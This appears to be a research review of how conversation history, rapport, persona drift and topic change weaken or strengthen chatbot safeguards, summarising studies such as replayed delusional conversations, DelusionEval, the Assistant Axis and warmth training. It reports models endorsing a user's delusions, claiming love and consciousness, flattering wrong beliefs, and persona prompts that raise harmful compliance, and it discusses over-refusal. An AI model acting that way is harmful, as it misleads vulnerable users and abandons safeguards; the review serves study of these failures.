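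With no conversation history, the models complied fully about three-quarters of the time. This fell to under 60% after two refusals and rose to just over 80% after two acceptances. The drop was larger than the rise, but compliance had less room to rise. On net, each kind of history changed a little under a quarter of the replies it could have changed. In a smaller test, models also complied considerably more often after accepting an unrelated request than after refusing one, so they were not just copying an earlier answer to the same question. Earlier refusals hardly affected replies to clearly harmless questions, which the models nearly always answered. For ambiguous questions, more compliance isn't necessarily worse, since many people have good reasons to ask them.

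Another fixed history worked through the task in stages, with an explanation, an assessment of feasibility and a limited demonstration. Six of the eight models complied less with the final request after this history, even though the chatbot in it had already helped with part of the task. If the models had simply imitated those earlier replies, they would have complied more. More than half of the replies that switched from compliance to refusal mentioned the earlier dialogue, compared with about 5% of those that stayed compliant. Yang and colleagues don't claim to know the mechanism, but the earlier steps may have made the purpose of the request clearer.

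Other experiments remove the model's earlier replies altogether, though they measure success at ordinary tasks rather than safety. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that in real conversations, models often did about as well with a reduced history as with the full one. In math problems spread over several turns, leaving out the model's earlier answers partly restored its performance, perhaps because premature answers had interfered with later ones. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared how models did on the same tasks with their earlier replies in the context and with a fresh start. In 34 pairings of model and task, the model succeeded only with a fresh start, and in 5, it succeeded only with its earlier replies.

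Removing replies also shortens the input, which could help by itself. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) separated the two effects and found that the model's own replies changed outcomes beyond what shortening explained. To find the influential replies, it also changed one at a time and replayed the recorded user messages, though a real user might have responded differently to the changed reply.

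The user's earlier messages also affect later replies. *DailySafe* (2026) kept the chatbot's replies and the final request fixed and edited one earlier user message to keep or remove a danger. In one case, a user plans to drive into a garage with 2.10 meters of clearance, having earlier given the vehicle's height as either 2.26 or 2.00 meters. With the danger present, GPT-6 Sol went along with the plan in 17.2% of trials and Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3%. With the danger removed, they did so in 85.0% and 73.3%. These recent models evidently used what the user had told them, even when the replies in between were identical. Claude Opus 5.5 also classified all the replies, including its own, which is a reason for some caution about its score.

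### One delusional history, five models

Nicholls and colleagues replayed the conversation with Lee, which gave the tested models far more to imitate than two short replies. By the end of the conversation, GPT-5 Instant was calling itself Anima and had helped Lee keep a log of evidence for his simulation theory.

Twelve test messages followed every version of the history. In them, Lee proposed actions such as stopping his psychiatric medication, cutting off his family or hiding his beliefs from a psychiatrist. Four more messages made sense only after the full conversation. Human coders rated each reply from 0 to 3 on several scales. The risk score averages the ratings for accepting the delusion, adding to it, advising the user to act on it, and making misleading claims about the AI itself. The safety score averages the ratings for challenging the delusion, showing concern, referring the user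 to outside support, and calming the situation.

| Model and score | No history | 50 turns | 116 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, risk | 0.77 | 1.50 | 2.12 |
| GPT-4o, safety | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, safety | 1.96 | 2.79 | 2.47 |

Gemini 3 Pro's risk score rose from 0.90 with no history to 2.08 with the full history. Grok 4.1 Fast was the riskiest model with no history, at 1.65, and its score did not change significantly. With 50 turns of history, GPT-5.2 Instant's risk score fell from 0.33 to 0.04 and its safety score rose from 1.71 to 2.71. Its replies after the full history were much the same as after 50 turns. Claude's risk score stayed low throughout, averaging 0.26.

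GPT-4o seems to have imitated the earlier replies in the conversation. With no history, it told Lee that it had no consciousness or emotions, but after the full conversation it called itself "an emergent mind", as GPT-5 Instant had done in the transcript. In one of the four extra messages, Nicholls and colleagues revealed the test and asked each model to assess the conversation. GPT-4o defended the earlier replies, although another model had written them. Gemini accurately described their failures, although it had continued the delusion in its other answers. It had the relevant knowledge but did not use it until asked directly.

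Claude and GPT-5.2 Instant did the opposite when given the same history. Claude typically interrupted with a phrase such as "Lee, I need to pause here", denied being conscious, took responsibility for the earlier replies and urged him to contact other people. GPT-5.2 quoted Lee's earlier statements back to him as reasons for concern. Nicholls and colleagues describe the difference as whether a model treats prior dialogue as "a worldview to inherit or as evidence to ...". In-context learning alone can't explain the difference, because all five models received the same history. Their training must have affected whether they continued the chatbot's side of the conversation or responded to the user's decline.

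Imitation still had some effect on Claude, whose safety score dropped from 2.79 after the 50-turn history to 2.47 after the 116-turn one. In a few replies to the longer history, Claude accepted part of the delusion to argue against a dangerous conclusion, and in one it used the name Anima again while steering Lee toward outside help. The riskier models also kept some trained behavior. All five models advised Lee to consult a prescriber before stopping his medication, but after the full history GPT-4o also offered to help him record what he perceived without the drugs.

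An informal test with Grok suggests that a model can take on a role without any earlier replies. When Lee declared his love with no conversation history, Grok answered that it had no emotions. After the researchers added the name Anima and references to shared discoveries to the message, Grok declared its love in return. Describing a past relationship with a chatbot may therefore prompt much the same behavior as actually having one.

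Nicholls and colleagues' experiment is small, with one reply for each of 200 combinations of model, history and message. They generated five more replies for two of these combinations and found the stance largely stable, but they did not repeat the other 198. The statistical tests compare only the 12 shared messages, so they could easily miss a moderate effect. Grok's increase in risk, for example, fell just short of significance (p = 0.052).

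Coders knew how much history came before each reply, though not which model had written it. A coder who expected long histories to cause harm might have rated those replies more severely, although this would not explain why two models improved. Agreement was good on the 40 replies that three people coded (an intraclass correlation of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement), but a single person coded 135 of the 195 scored replies. All the evidence comes from one fictional man, Lee, with one kind of delusion. Because the researchers never changed the chatbot's replies while keeping Lee's messages the same, they can't tell how much of GPT-4o's decline came from imitating earlier replies.

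### Histories from real users

*DelusionEval*, by Moore and colleagues, uses more varied material: 589 histories of up to 20 messages each, from 18 people in the Stanford logs. After each user message, the tested model wrote a reply, and a judge model checked it for one of 16 behaviors, such as endorsing a delusion or expressing romantic interest. The behaviors are grouped into five categories: delusional, relationship, sycophancy, facilitating harm and discouraging harm.

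The tested models did not just imitate the earlier replies. The chatbots' original replies in these histories showed the delusional behaviors 86.2% of the time, and a model that only copied them would have come close to that rate. GPT-5.4 showed the behaviors in 15.6% of its replies, GPT-4o in 50.3% and Grok 4.20 in about 70%. The deliberate choice of harmful passages explains part of the gap, but all the models had the same earlier replies in their context, and their highest and lowest rates differed by more than 50 percentage points.

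To test longer histories, Moore and colleagues extended each passage with up to 400 of the messages that came just before it in the same conversation. With 350 added messages, the model failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1% of its replies to users expressing suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0% without them. The model was evidently GPT-5.4, which they used for these tests.

This comparison rests on 40 histories from six people, or about 350 replies at the starting point. The 41.1% figure rests on fewer replies, because it includes only passages with at least 350 messages before them. The two figures come from different sets of passages, and passages from deep in very long conversations may be harder to answer well regardless of how much of the conversation the model sees. Moore and colleagues repeated some comparisons with the same passages at every length, but they report these checks for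 discouraging violence and for delusional behavior, not for self-harm.

The regression that Moore and colleagues used to separate the length of a history from the behavior of the replies in it has this form:

*y* = α + β₁(*N* / 100) + β₂(*p* / 0.1) + ε

Here *y* is 1 if the reply shows the behavior and 0 if not, *N* is the number of added messages, and *p* is the share of earlier chatbot replies that show the same behavior. The constant α is the starting rate, and ε is what the other terms don't explain. β₁ estimates how much the probability of the behavior changes with 100 more messages when *p* stays the same. β₂ estimates how much it changes when *p* rises by 10 percentage points and the number of messages stays the same.

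If models only imitated how often a behavior had appeared before, β₁, the coefficient for conversation length, would be close to zero. With 100 more messages, GPT-5.4 discouraged harm less often, and its rate of relationship behaviors rose by about 6 percentage points and its rate of delusional behaviors by about 4. β₁ was indistinguishable from zero for facilitating harm and for sycophancy. Moore and colleagues conclude that length has an effect beyond that of the content of earlier replies.

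However, the regression may underestimate the effect of imitation. A history with 5 delusional replies out of 10 has the same *p* as one with 50 out of 100, although the second gives the model ten times as many examples to follow. If the number of examples matters, as research on in-context learning suggests, part of its effect will appear in β₁ as an effect of length. The same happens if one behavior encourages another. A chatbot that has claimed to be sentient may be more likely to express love, but *p* for romantic interest doesn't count the claims of sentience. The regression also doesn't adjust for the user's messages, which can become more extreme over hundreds of turns too.

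### Answers that change after debate or reading

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how a model's answers change with context other than earlier replies it could simply copy. The researchers asked a model a question, gave it a task, then asked the question again. In the debate condition, two models argued opposite sides for several rounds. In the persuasion condition, one model spent ten rounds trying to change another's answer. Both conditions used moral dilemmas and requests that one model had accepted and the other refused. In the other conditions, the model read long texts by or about political figures, or researched them online, and the questions concerned political issues such as gun control. The table shows how often the model's stated answer changed.

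| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Online research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0% | 9.5% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 10.8% |

The debate results are hard to explain if models simply imitate their earlier replies. Each model had been arguing for its own side, so imitation should have reinforced its first answer. But GPT-5 changed its answer more than half the time, so the other model's messages must often have outweighed its own, unless it had already made concessions during the debate.

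A changed answer can be safer than the original. Geng and colleagues count changes in both directions, so their count for safety requests could include moves from accepting to refusing. They report that Claude often refused these requests and tended to persuade its partner that they were harmful, so some of GPT-5's changes may have made it more cautious. Their main results also don't show how often a model changes its answer when asked the same question twice with nothing in between, so some of the changes could be ordinary variation between replies.

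Geng and colleagues also measured behavior, by giving the model a task in which its choice of tool or action implied an opinion. For example, a model that had expressed support for veganism might have to choose a restaurant. In the debates, 40.0% of Claude Sonnet 4's choices changed, compared with 24.9% of its stated answers. When the researchers varied the persuasion from 2 to 10 rounds, stated answers mostly changed early, but choices kept changing as the conversation went on. A safety check that asks a model for its opinion after a few turns could therefore miss later changes in what it does.

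Models also changed their answers after reading text, when they had no earlier replies on the subject to imitate. With two conservative books, the changes generally grew as the text increased from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens. With two progressive books, the model usually changed its answer early or not at all. The models' initial answers leaned progressive, which left more room for change in the other direction. Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading the complete conservative texts, and still changed between 83% and 90% when the researchers hid up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to each question. Geng and colleagues attribute this to the general framing of the text rather than to particular facts. A similar effect may explain some of the influence of length that remained in the *DelusionEval* regression.

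### What replayed histories miss

Claude Opus 4.5's scores after 116 turns, like those in Anthropic's prefilling tests, measure how well it recovers from another model's replies. Had it written the earlier replies itself, it might never have called itself Anima or helped Lee record evidence of a simulation. The same test may be too lenient for a riskier model. Some of Grok's replies to Lee were more emotionally intense than the history it had received, so the conversation might have been in a worse state if Grok had written the replies in all 116 turns.

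Nicholls and colleagues accept this limit in return for giving every model the same history. They also argue that, in practice, a user may continue an old conversation after the developer has replaced the model, which makes replay the more realistic test in such cases.

Nicholls and colleagues also point out that the API presents inserted replies exactly as it presents a model's own, so the model has no formal way to tell them apart. But it can recognize inserted replies from the writing. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* with harmless preferences, such as consistently choosing independent games over big-budget ones. They inserted text in which the model appeared to prefer the opposite, then looked at its next answer and asked whether it had written the text. Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on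 where they appeared, and never denied writing text that was its own.

Models also returned to their usual preference without identifying the inserted text as foreign. Claude Opus 4.5 did this in 28% of cases when the insertion was a complete earlier reply. An unfamiliar style mainly affected whether models identified the text as foreign, while an unfamiliar opinion mainly affected whether they went back to their own. This makes the safer models' good results harder to interpret. GPT-5 Instant's replies to Lee contradicted much of what Claude would normally write, which may have made it easier for Claude to break away from them. Gradual drift in Claude's own words might have been harder to reverse, because each reply would have been closer to its usual behavior.

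It isn't clear how much this matters in long chats. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 was good at identifying inserted replies in transcripts of programming work but did little better than chance in ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Some of this ability came from formatting that the test software accidentally added. *DelusionEval* may contain a similar clue, because its privacy software replaced users' names with fictional full names, some with professional titles. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that these names could look out of place in a casual chat and suggest to a model that it was being evaluated.

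Replay also prevents a model from imitating its own earlier replies, since the tested model's replies in *DelusionEval* were never added to the conversation. Suppose a model challenges a delusion in its second reply. In a live conversation, that challenge would stay in the context and make another one more likely, but in the replay, the third reply follows the original chatbot's endorsement instead. This probably makes a cautious model look worse than it would in a live conversation. Replay also misses cases in which a model's first small concession leads it to make more.

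## Rapport and persona drift

Conversations often become warmer as they get longer. In the Stanford chat logs, romantic messages were more common in long conversations than in short ones, and in *DelusionEval*, GPT-5.4 showed relationship behaviors more often as the replayed history grew. A direct test of whether rapport itself weakens safeguards would compare friendly and businesslike conversations of equal length. Most of the evidence comes from less direct studies, which track changes inside models as conversations become personal or train models to be warmer.

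### Finding the Assistant Axis

After training, a model normally replies as a helpful assistant, but it can also play a pirate or a poet. For *The Assistant Axis*, published in January 2026, researchers looked for a pattern in a model's internal activity that separates the assistant from other characters. They studied three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, in four steps:

1. They had the model play 275 characters, including a tutor, a ghost and a bard. As each character, it answered the same 240 questions five times, each time with a different system prompt.
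2. A judge model picked out the answers in which the tested model had taken on the character.
3. The researchers recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer of its network as it writes, and averaged them for each character.
4. They did the same for the model's default assistant character, then subtracted the average for the other characters from the average for the assistant.

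The result is a direction, the Assistant Axis:

*v* = *a*(assistant) − *a*(other characters)

Each *a* is a long list of numbers. To place a reply on the axis, the researchers multiply its average activations *h* by *v*, number by number, and add up the products (*h* · *v*). A high total means the model's activity resembles the assistant's. Suppose the lists had only two numbers, (4, 1) for the assistant and (1, 1) for the other characters. Then *v* would be (3, 0), and only the first number would affect a reply's position, because the second is the same for the assistant and the other characters.

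Two checks support this reading of the axis. First, the characters differed from one another most along a similar direction, with bards and ghosts at one end, reviewers and consultants at the other, and the assistant almost at the consultants' end. Second, the researchers altered the models' activations during replies. When they pushed Qwen away from the assistant and asked it to act as a debugger, it claimed to be "Alex Carter, a seasoned software developer".

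The axis is only one way to measure the assistant character. *Many Are My Names* (2026) built a similar direction but used it only as a scale and did not claim it was unique.

### Which conversations cause drift

The researchers then had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 play users talking to the three models about coding, writing, emotional problems or the nature of AI. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns for each subject and pairing of models. At each turn, they averaged the activations across the conversations and found where the average fell on the axis.

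In coding and writing conversations, the models drifted slightly but stayed within the assistant's usual range. They drifted much further in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical conversations about AI. All three models showed this pattern with all three simulated users.

Length can't be the only cause of drift, since coding conversations of similar length moved the models very little. But this doesn't show that rapport is the cause, because therapy-like conversations differ from coding ones in subject as well as warmth, and philosophical conversations, which need not be friendly, also caused a lot of drift. One message that moved a model away from the assistant persona began "You're still hedging". Others that did so asked the model to describe its experiences or write in a particular voice, or disclosed emotional vulnerability. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and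 edits kept models close to the assistant persona.

A numerical summary of the latest user message's meaning explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The researchers didn't test the latest message and the model's previous position together, so it's unclear how much the conversation history adds.

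Fifteen turns may also be too few to show drift in coding. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organizations in long coding sessions and found substantial drift in some models, mostly in their tone and how they described themselves. It compared each model with its own results after filler text, so the amount of text alone doesn't explain the drift. Compaction did not reliably reset it, but a one-time corrective "anchor" largely restored the usual assistant tone. These sessions were about work, though, and a change in tone doesn't show that safeguards weakened.

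### Distance from the assistant and harmful replies

*The Assistant Axis* tested whether drift matters for safety using two-turn conversations. In the first turn, the model played one of the 275 characters and answered an unrelated question, which placed it somewhere on the axis. In the second, it received one of 440 harmful questions. The further the first reply was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the model answered the second question harmfully (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). Replies near the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful answers.

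These correlations mean position explained roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harm, so the character mattered too. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The researchers conclude that leaving the assistant character makes harmful traits possible but not inevitable. The experiment also involved no rapport and almost no accumulated context, because the model moved away from the assistant only when a prompt told it to play someone else.

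Movement along the axis can also make a model safer as a conversation continues. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) gave models a persona at the start, which made them more likely to comply with harmful requests. As the dialogues went on, the models refused more of these requests and behaved more like the same models without a persona. In dialogues centered on the persona, they also refused more harmless requests. Qwen showed a similar recovery in *The Assistant Axis*. It played an information broker who helped with insider trading, until a series of practical questions brought it back into the assistant's range. When the user next asked about obtaining a fake passport, it refused in half of its attempts, although it had consistently answered earlier unethical requests.

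The researchers also limited how far a model could move, a method they call activation capping:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(*h* · *v* − *τ*, 0)

Here *τ* is the lowest position allowed. With *v* scaled to a length of 1 and *τ* set to 10, a position of 7 gives min(−3, 0) = −3, so the formula adds three units of *v* and raises the position to 10. A position of 12 gives 0, so nothing changes. The researchers set *τ* at about the assistant's average position and applied the cap at several layers at once.

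Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the setting that did best on these same tests, so the results probably overstate somewhat how well capping works. The harmful replies were responses to jailbreaks, prompts that deliberately tell a model to play a character willing to do harm.

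The evidence for ordinary users is a few example conversations. In one, a simulated user grew attached to Llama, which was cautious at first but later claimed a special relationship with the user. When the user spoke of leaving the world behind, Llama encouraged it. The researchers then replayed the same user messages with capping, and Llama stayed engaged, suggested contact with other people and recognized the signs of serious distress. The user's attachment was the same both times, so it did not make the unsafe reply inevitable. But capping also changed Llama's earlier replies, so the later improvement may have come partly from a better conversation history. None of the models was a frontier model, and the researchers turned off Qwen's reasoning mode, so the results may not apply to current products.

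### Models trained to be warmer

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026; preprint July 2025) trained models to be warmer instead of changing the conversation. They had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style, keeping the content the same. They then trained five models on these conversations, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, and compared each with its original version on questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

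The warm models made more errors on all four sets of questions, by 4.9 to 8.6 percentage points on average. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, higher than any of these averages. The gap between the warm and original models also depended on what the user added to the question.

| What the user added | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
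| Closeness to the model | no significant difference from 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference toward the model | 5.2 |
| A wrong belief | 11 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Overall, the warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm a user's wrong belief. When Ibrahim and colleagues instead trained three of the models to be cold and direct, the models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher to 13 points lower than the originals'. Training itself therefore probably did not cause the warm models' additional errors.

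On AdvBench, warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates. The training data may partly explain this. Ibrahim and colleagues drew it equally from six kinds of conversation, including refusals, in part to keep the models from learning to stop refusing. A companion chatbot trained only on affectionate conversations might behave differently. AdvBench also consists of plainly harmful requests, so it may miss weaknesses that appear when a request is ambiguous or follows a long conversation.

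These results are only indirect evidence about rapport. Training a model to be warm changes its weights, so it is warmer with everyone from the first message, while rapport exists only in the text of one conversation. Rapport also depends on the user, who may confide in a reserved model or ask a warm one only for a recipe.

Two of the tests by Ibrahim and colleagues come closer to rapport. In one, they used the system prompt to ask ordinary models to be warm, without changing their weights, and found smaller and less consistent losses of accuracy. In the other, they added one statement in which the user expressed closeness, and the warm models' disadvantage did not change significantly. Neither test involved a relationship that had developed over many messages, and both measured accuracy rather than refusals.

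### Warmth in safe and unsafe replies

Nicholls and colleagues had coders rate the warmth of each reply in the study with Lee from 0 to 3, separately from its risk and safety. Warmth was not consistently associated with either. GPT-4o had the lowest average warmth of the five models (1.77) but was among the riskiest. Claude Opus 4.5 was one of the two safest, and its warmth score rose from 2.17 after 50 turns of history to 2.80 after all 116, the highest in the study.

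Claude used its relationship with Lee to make its interventions easier to accept, for example by telling him, "I'm not abandoning you". GPT-5.2 Instant was kind but more formal, and told him it should never be his only support. When Lee described suicide as a kind of transformation, Gemini 3 Pro also appealed to the relationship by saying it needed him, but it argued within the simulation theory and left the delusion intact. Closeness alone therefore did not determine whether a model challenged Lee's beliefs.

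The one exception was that the warmest replies tended to include misleading claims about the AI, because a chatbot that declares its love implies that it has feelings. The study measured the warmth of the tested replies, but all five models received the same increasingly intimate conversation history, so it can't show how they would have answered Lee after a less intimate one.

Rapport may affect the user more than the model. Nicholls and colleagues suggest that warmth increases trust, which could make a person more willing to accept a referral from a safe model or a delusion from an unsafe one. It could also make someone depend on a safe model. The study had no real users, so it couldn't test these possibilities.

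### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have varied only the friendliness of the earlier conversation and then measured refusals or crisis referrals. Tests with simulated users who seek dependence don't isolate the effect of friendliness either, because those users also make different requests.

The closest design is in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025). For about two weeks, 38 students used a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini, producing an average of 34,416 tokens each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts in which readers of a Reddit forum had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, and counted the replies that suggested the person was not at fault at all. Each model answered with no chat history, with a student's chat history, and with unrelated conversations of the same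 length.

Unrelated conversations raised the share of these uncritical replies by 9 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout. The students' own conversations raised it by 12 and 25 points. By this rough comparison, personal history added 3 and 10 points beyond the effect of length. The Llama result is less reliable because many long histories made the model write nonsense, so Jain and colleagues excluded 55% of the unrelated histories and 38% of the students' own. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini, a student's history raised the share by only 2 and 4 points, and GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

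A memory profile, which summarized what a student's conversations had revealed, had a much larger effect on some models. Together with an instruction to personalize, it raised the rate of agreement by 45 points for Gemini and 33 for Claude. A product with memory could make a model more agreeable in a new chat, before any rapport has formed. But the students mostly asked about everyday matters such as coursework and budgeting, so their histories were personal but not necessarily friendly. The study also measured agreement rather than compliance with dangerous requests, and a model that is too agreeable about a family quarrel might still refuse those.

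To isolate the effect of rapport, researchers could write pairs of conversations on the same subjects, with the same number of turns and tokens. The user and chatbot would be affectionate in one version and polite and brisk in the other. Both versions would end with the same test messages, such as a harmful request, a statement of suicidal intent and a harmless question that sounds alarming. The harmless question would show whether a model had become less cautious in general or had only stopped refusing unnecessarily.

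The hardest part would be keeping the information equal between the warm and businesslike versions. People tell a trusted listener more, and a model has better grounds for concern when the user has mentioned despair, so the user in the businesslike version would have to disclose the same facts in a flatter tone. Researchers should also vary the warmth of the user's messages and the chatbot's replies separately, which makes four versions of each conversation. Otherwise, a model that became more permissive might only be imitating the earlier replies.

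Methods for producing conversations with different levels of rapport already exist. In *MATE* (2025), people answered 33 increasingly personal questions, GPT-4o replied with disclosures of similar depth, and participants rated their closeness to it after every 11 questions. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), researchers studied how people were affected by five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. These versions could write the cooler and warmer replies, and an unmodified model could then answer the test messages.

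To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in refusals from 90% to 80%, the experiment would need about 200 independent replies for each version. Repeated replies to the same conversation would not count as independent. Running the experiment at several lengths, such as 10, 50 and 200 turns, would show whether the effect of rapport grows. If the gap between versions were the same at every length, that would mean friendliness affects refusals but does not explain why they decline as a conversation continues.

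## Gradual change of topic

A conversation can drift from one topic to another without the user planning it. For example, a hypothetical runner asks a chatbot for a half-marathon training plan, then for a shorter version because she is starting three weeks late. Next, she mentions that her shin hurts after runs and asks for stretches. She then asks whether to take ibuprofen before or after training. In her next message, she says her leg aches at night and asks for a relaxing bedtime routine. Finally, she asks what pace to aim for on Sunday's 18-kilometer run.

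Each request has a sensible answer, and none is an obvious place to stop. But pain that lasts into the night, painkillers that may mask it and increasing distance together suggest a possible stress fracture. A good reply to the last message would tell her to skip the run and see a doctor, although the same question in a new conversation could be answered with just a pace. Mathias Habib's family describes a similar but far more serious progression.

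A model could fail the runner by not connecting the pain, the pills and the lost sleep. Or several turns of helping her train might make it more willing to agree when she asks directly about running on a leg that hurts at night, even if it would have objected at the start. The gradual change of topic itself weakens the safeguard only in the second case. There is little direct evidence on either kind of failure, partly because, as Geng and colleagues note, much of the research on changes in models' beliefs and behavior uses adversarial methods to cause those changes.

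### Measuring the distance between messages

*Time-To-Inconsistency* offers a way to measure drift. Li, Krishnan and Padman gave nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, 700 questions from 39 academic subjects. If a model's first answer was correct, they sent up to eight follow-up messages pressing it to change its answer and recorded when it first gave a wrong one. They analyzed 36,951 turns, which implies about 4,100 to 6,300 conversations.

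The researchers used software that converts each user message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They calculated the drift between one message and the next as

*d*ₜ = 1 − cos(*e*ₜ₋₁, *e*ₜ)

Here *e*ₜ is the embedding of message *t*, and the cosine is close to 1 when two messages have similar meanings. Cumulative drift is the sum of these distances up to the current message. Four messages with successive distances of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 have a cumulative drift of 0.6. Distances of 0, 0 and 0.6 give the same total but include an abrupt shift.

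For GPT-4o, abrupt shifts in topic were associated with a per-turn failure rate about 4.7 times as high. Cumulative drift appeared to delay the first wrong answer, making the time to it 1.4 to 2.6 times as long, depending on the model. The study concludes that models adapt to gradual change, and that how fast the topic shifts matters more than how far it moves in total.

The protective effect is doubtful. The estimates of 1.4 to 2.6 come from a statistical model that summarizes drift over a whole conversation. A conversation that lasts eight turns accumulates drift over more turns than one that fails at the second, so long survival would produce high cumulative drift even if drift had no effect. A second model, which compares conversations turn by turn and is less exposed to this problem, also showed a protective effect. But elsewhere the paper describes the quarter of conversations with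 the most cumulative drift as high-risk, with a median of 4.2 rounds before failure, compared with 7.8 or more for low-risk ones. Either the description of these groups is wrong or the findings conflict.

The follow-up messages, which included "Are you sure?", an insult, and a claim that most people disagreed, also never moved to a new subject. Because the researchers used the same eight templates for every question, the distances mostly reflect changes in the kind of pressure, not a change of topic like the runner's move from a training plan to night pain. A model that stands by a correct chemistry answer under such pressure may still miss a suicidal user's warning signs.

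### A harmless question first

Psychologists call people's tendency to agree to a larger request after agreeing to a smaller one foot-in-the-door. If chatbots behaved this way, every harmless answer in a drifting conversation would make the next concession more likely. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Til Jordan mainly tested the opposite technique, in which someone makes an excessive request, is turned down and then asks for less. One of the comparison conditions is directly relevant to drift.

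Jordan wrote 60 target requests, each asking which real institution of a certain kind most deserved a negative judgment, in the model's opinion. Each conversation ended with one of these requests, and there were four versions:

- **Cold:** the target request was the whole conversation.
- **Warm-up:** the model first answered a neutral factual question about the same kind of institution.
- **Retreat:** the model first received an exaggerated version, which asked it to rank every such institution and declare the ranking objectively correct. It usually refused.
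- **Unrelated refusal:** the model first received an exaggerated request on a different topic.

Nine models received each version of each request ten times. Two judge models from other developers scored the final reply, and Jordan counted it as compliant only if both agreed. The table shows how often the models complied in three of the versions.

| Model | Cold | Warm-up | Retreat |
|---|---|---|---|
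| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |

The warm-up lowered compliance in all nine models, by an average of 17.8 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant in seven. Under a simple foot-in-the-door account, compliance should have risen, because the model had just helped with a question on the same subject. Refusing first had mixed effects. The retreat raised compliance in four Claude models and lowered it in Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An unrelated refusal raised compliance only in Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

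Other experiments do show something like a foot-in-the-door effect. Jordan cites one in which researchers scripted an earlier turn where the model complied, and the share of objectionable requests that GPT-5 mini did not refuse rose from 32.7% to 65.8%. Yang and colleagues likewise found that models complied more often with cybersecurity questions after two inserted replies in which the model accepted a request. The results may differ because of what the model conceded in its earlier replies. An answer to a neutral question gives the model no concession to imitate, so a run of harmless turns may pose little risk until the model first gives a doubtful reply.

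Jordan's result rests on target requests from a single family. An opinion about an institution is not dangerous, so some of the extra refusals may have been over-refusals. Jordan did not test a harmless first question on an unrelated subject, which would show whether any earlier exchange has this effect. A two-turn conversation also can't reproduce a drift that takes dozens of turns.

In another test, Jordan had models rewrite 265 requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The tested models had sometimes refused the originals, but they answered 263 of the rewritten versions in all four attempts. The requests came from the benign and controversial parts of public test sets, not the plainly harmful part. For such subjects, refusal seems to depend more on the kind of output requested than on the topic. A conversation could therefore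 drift far into a sensitive subject without a refusal if the user asks for explanations.

### Conversations without a user

The model may also affect the direction of a conversation. Ko and Geiping studied this by having models debate 20 controversial topics against either a copy of themselves or another model. They converted every reply into an embedding and compared where the debates ended after 20 turns.

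When a model debated a copy of itself, its final replies across debates were closer to each other than to any other model's. Ko and Geiping measured this by dividing the squared distance to the nearest other model's final replies by the spread of the model's own, so a value above 1 indicates the pattern. The values ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. The pattern remained when the two copies had no assigned sides, so the debate format did not create it.

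When different models debated, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each debated itself, but some models moved much more than others. Claude Haiku moved least and led its partners to comment on the conversation itself. Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 led theirs to flatter more. Ko and Geiping also cite an earlier Anthropic finding that more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved, without anyone asking for it, from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic, nearly wordless exchanges.

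In debates between different models, the Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to drift toward neutral positions rather than extremes, whichever side they had started on.

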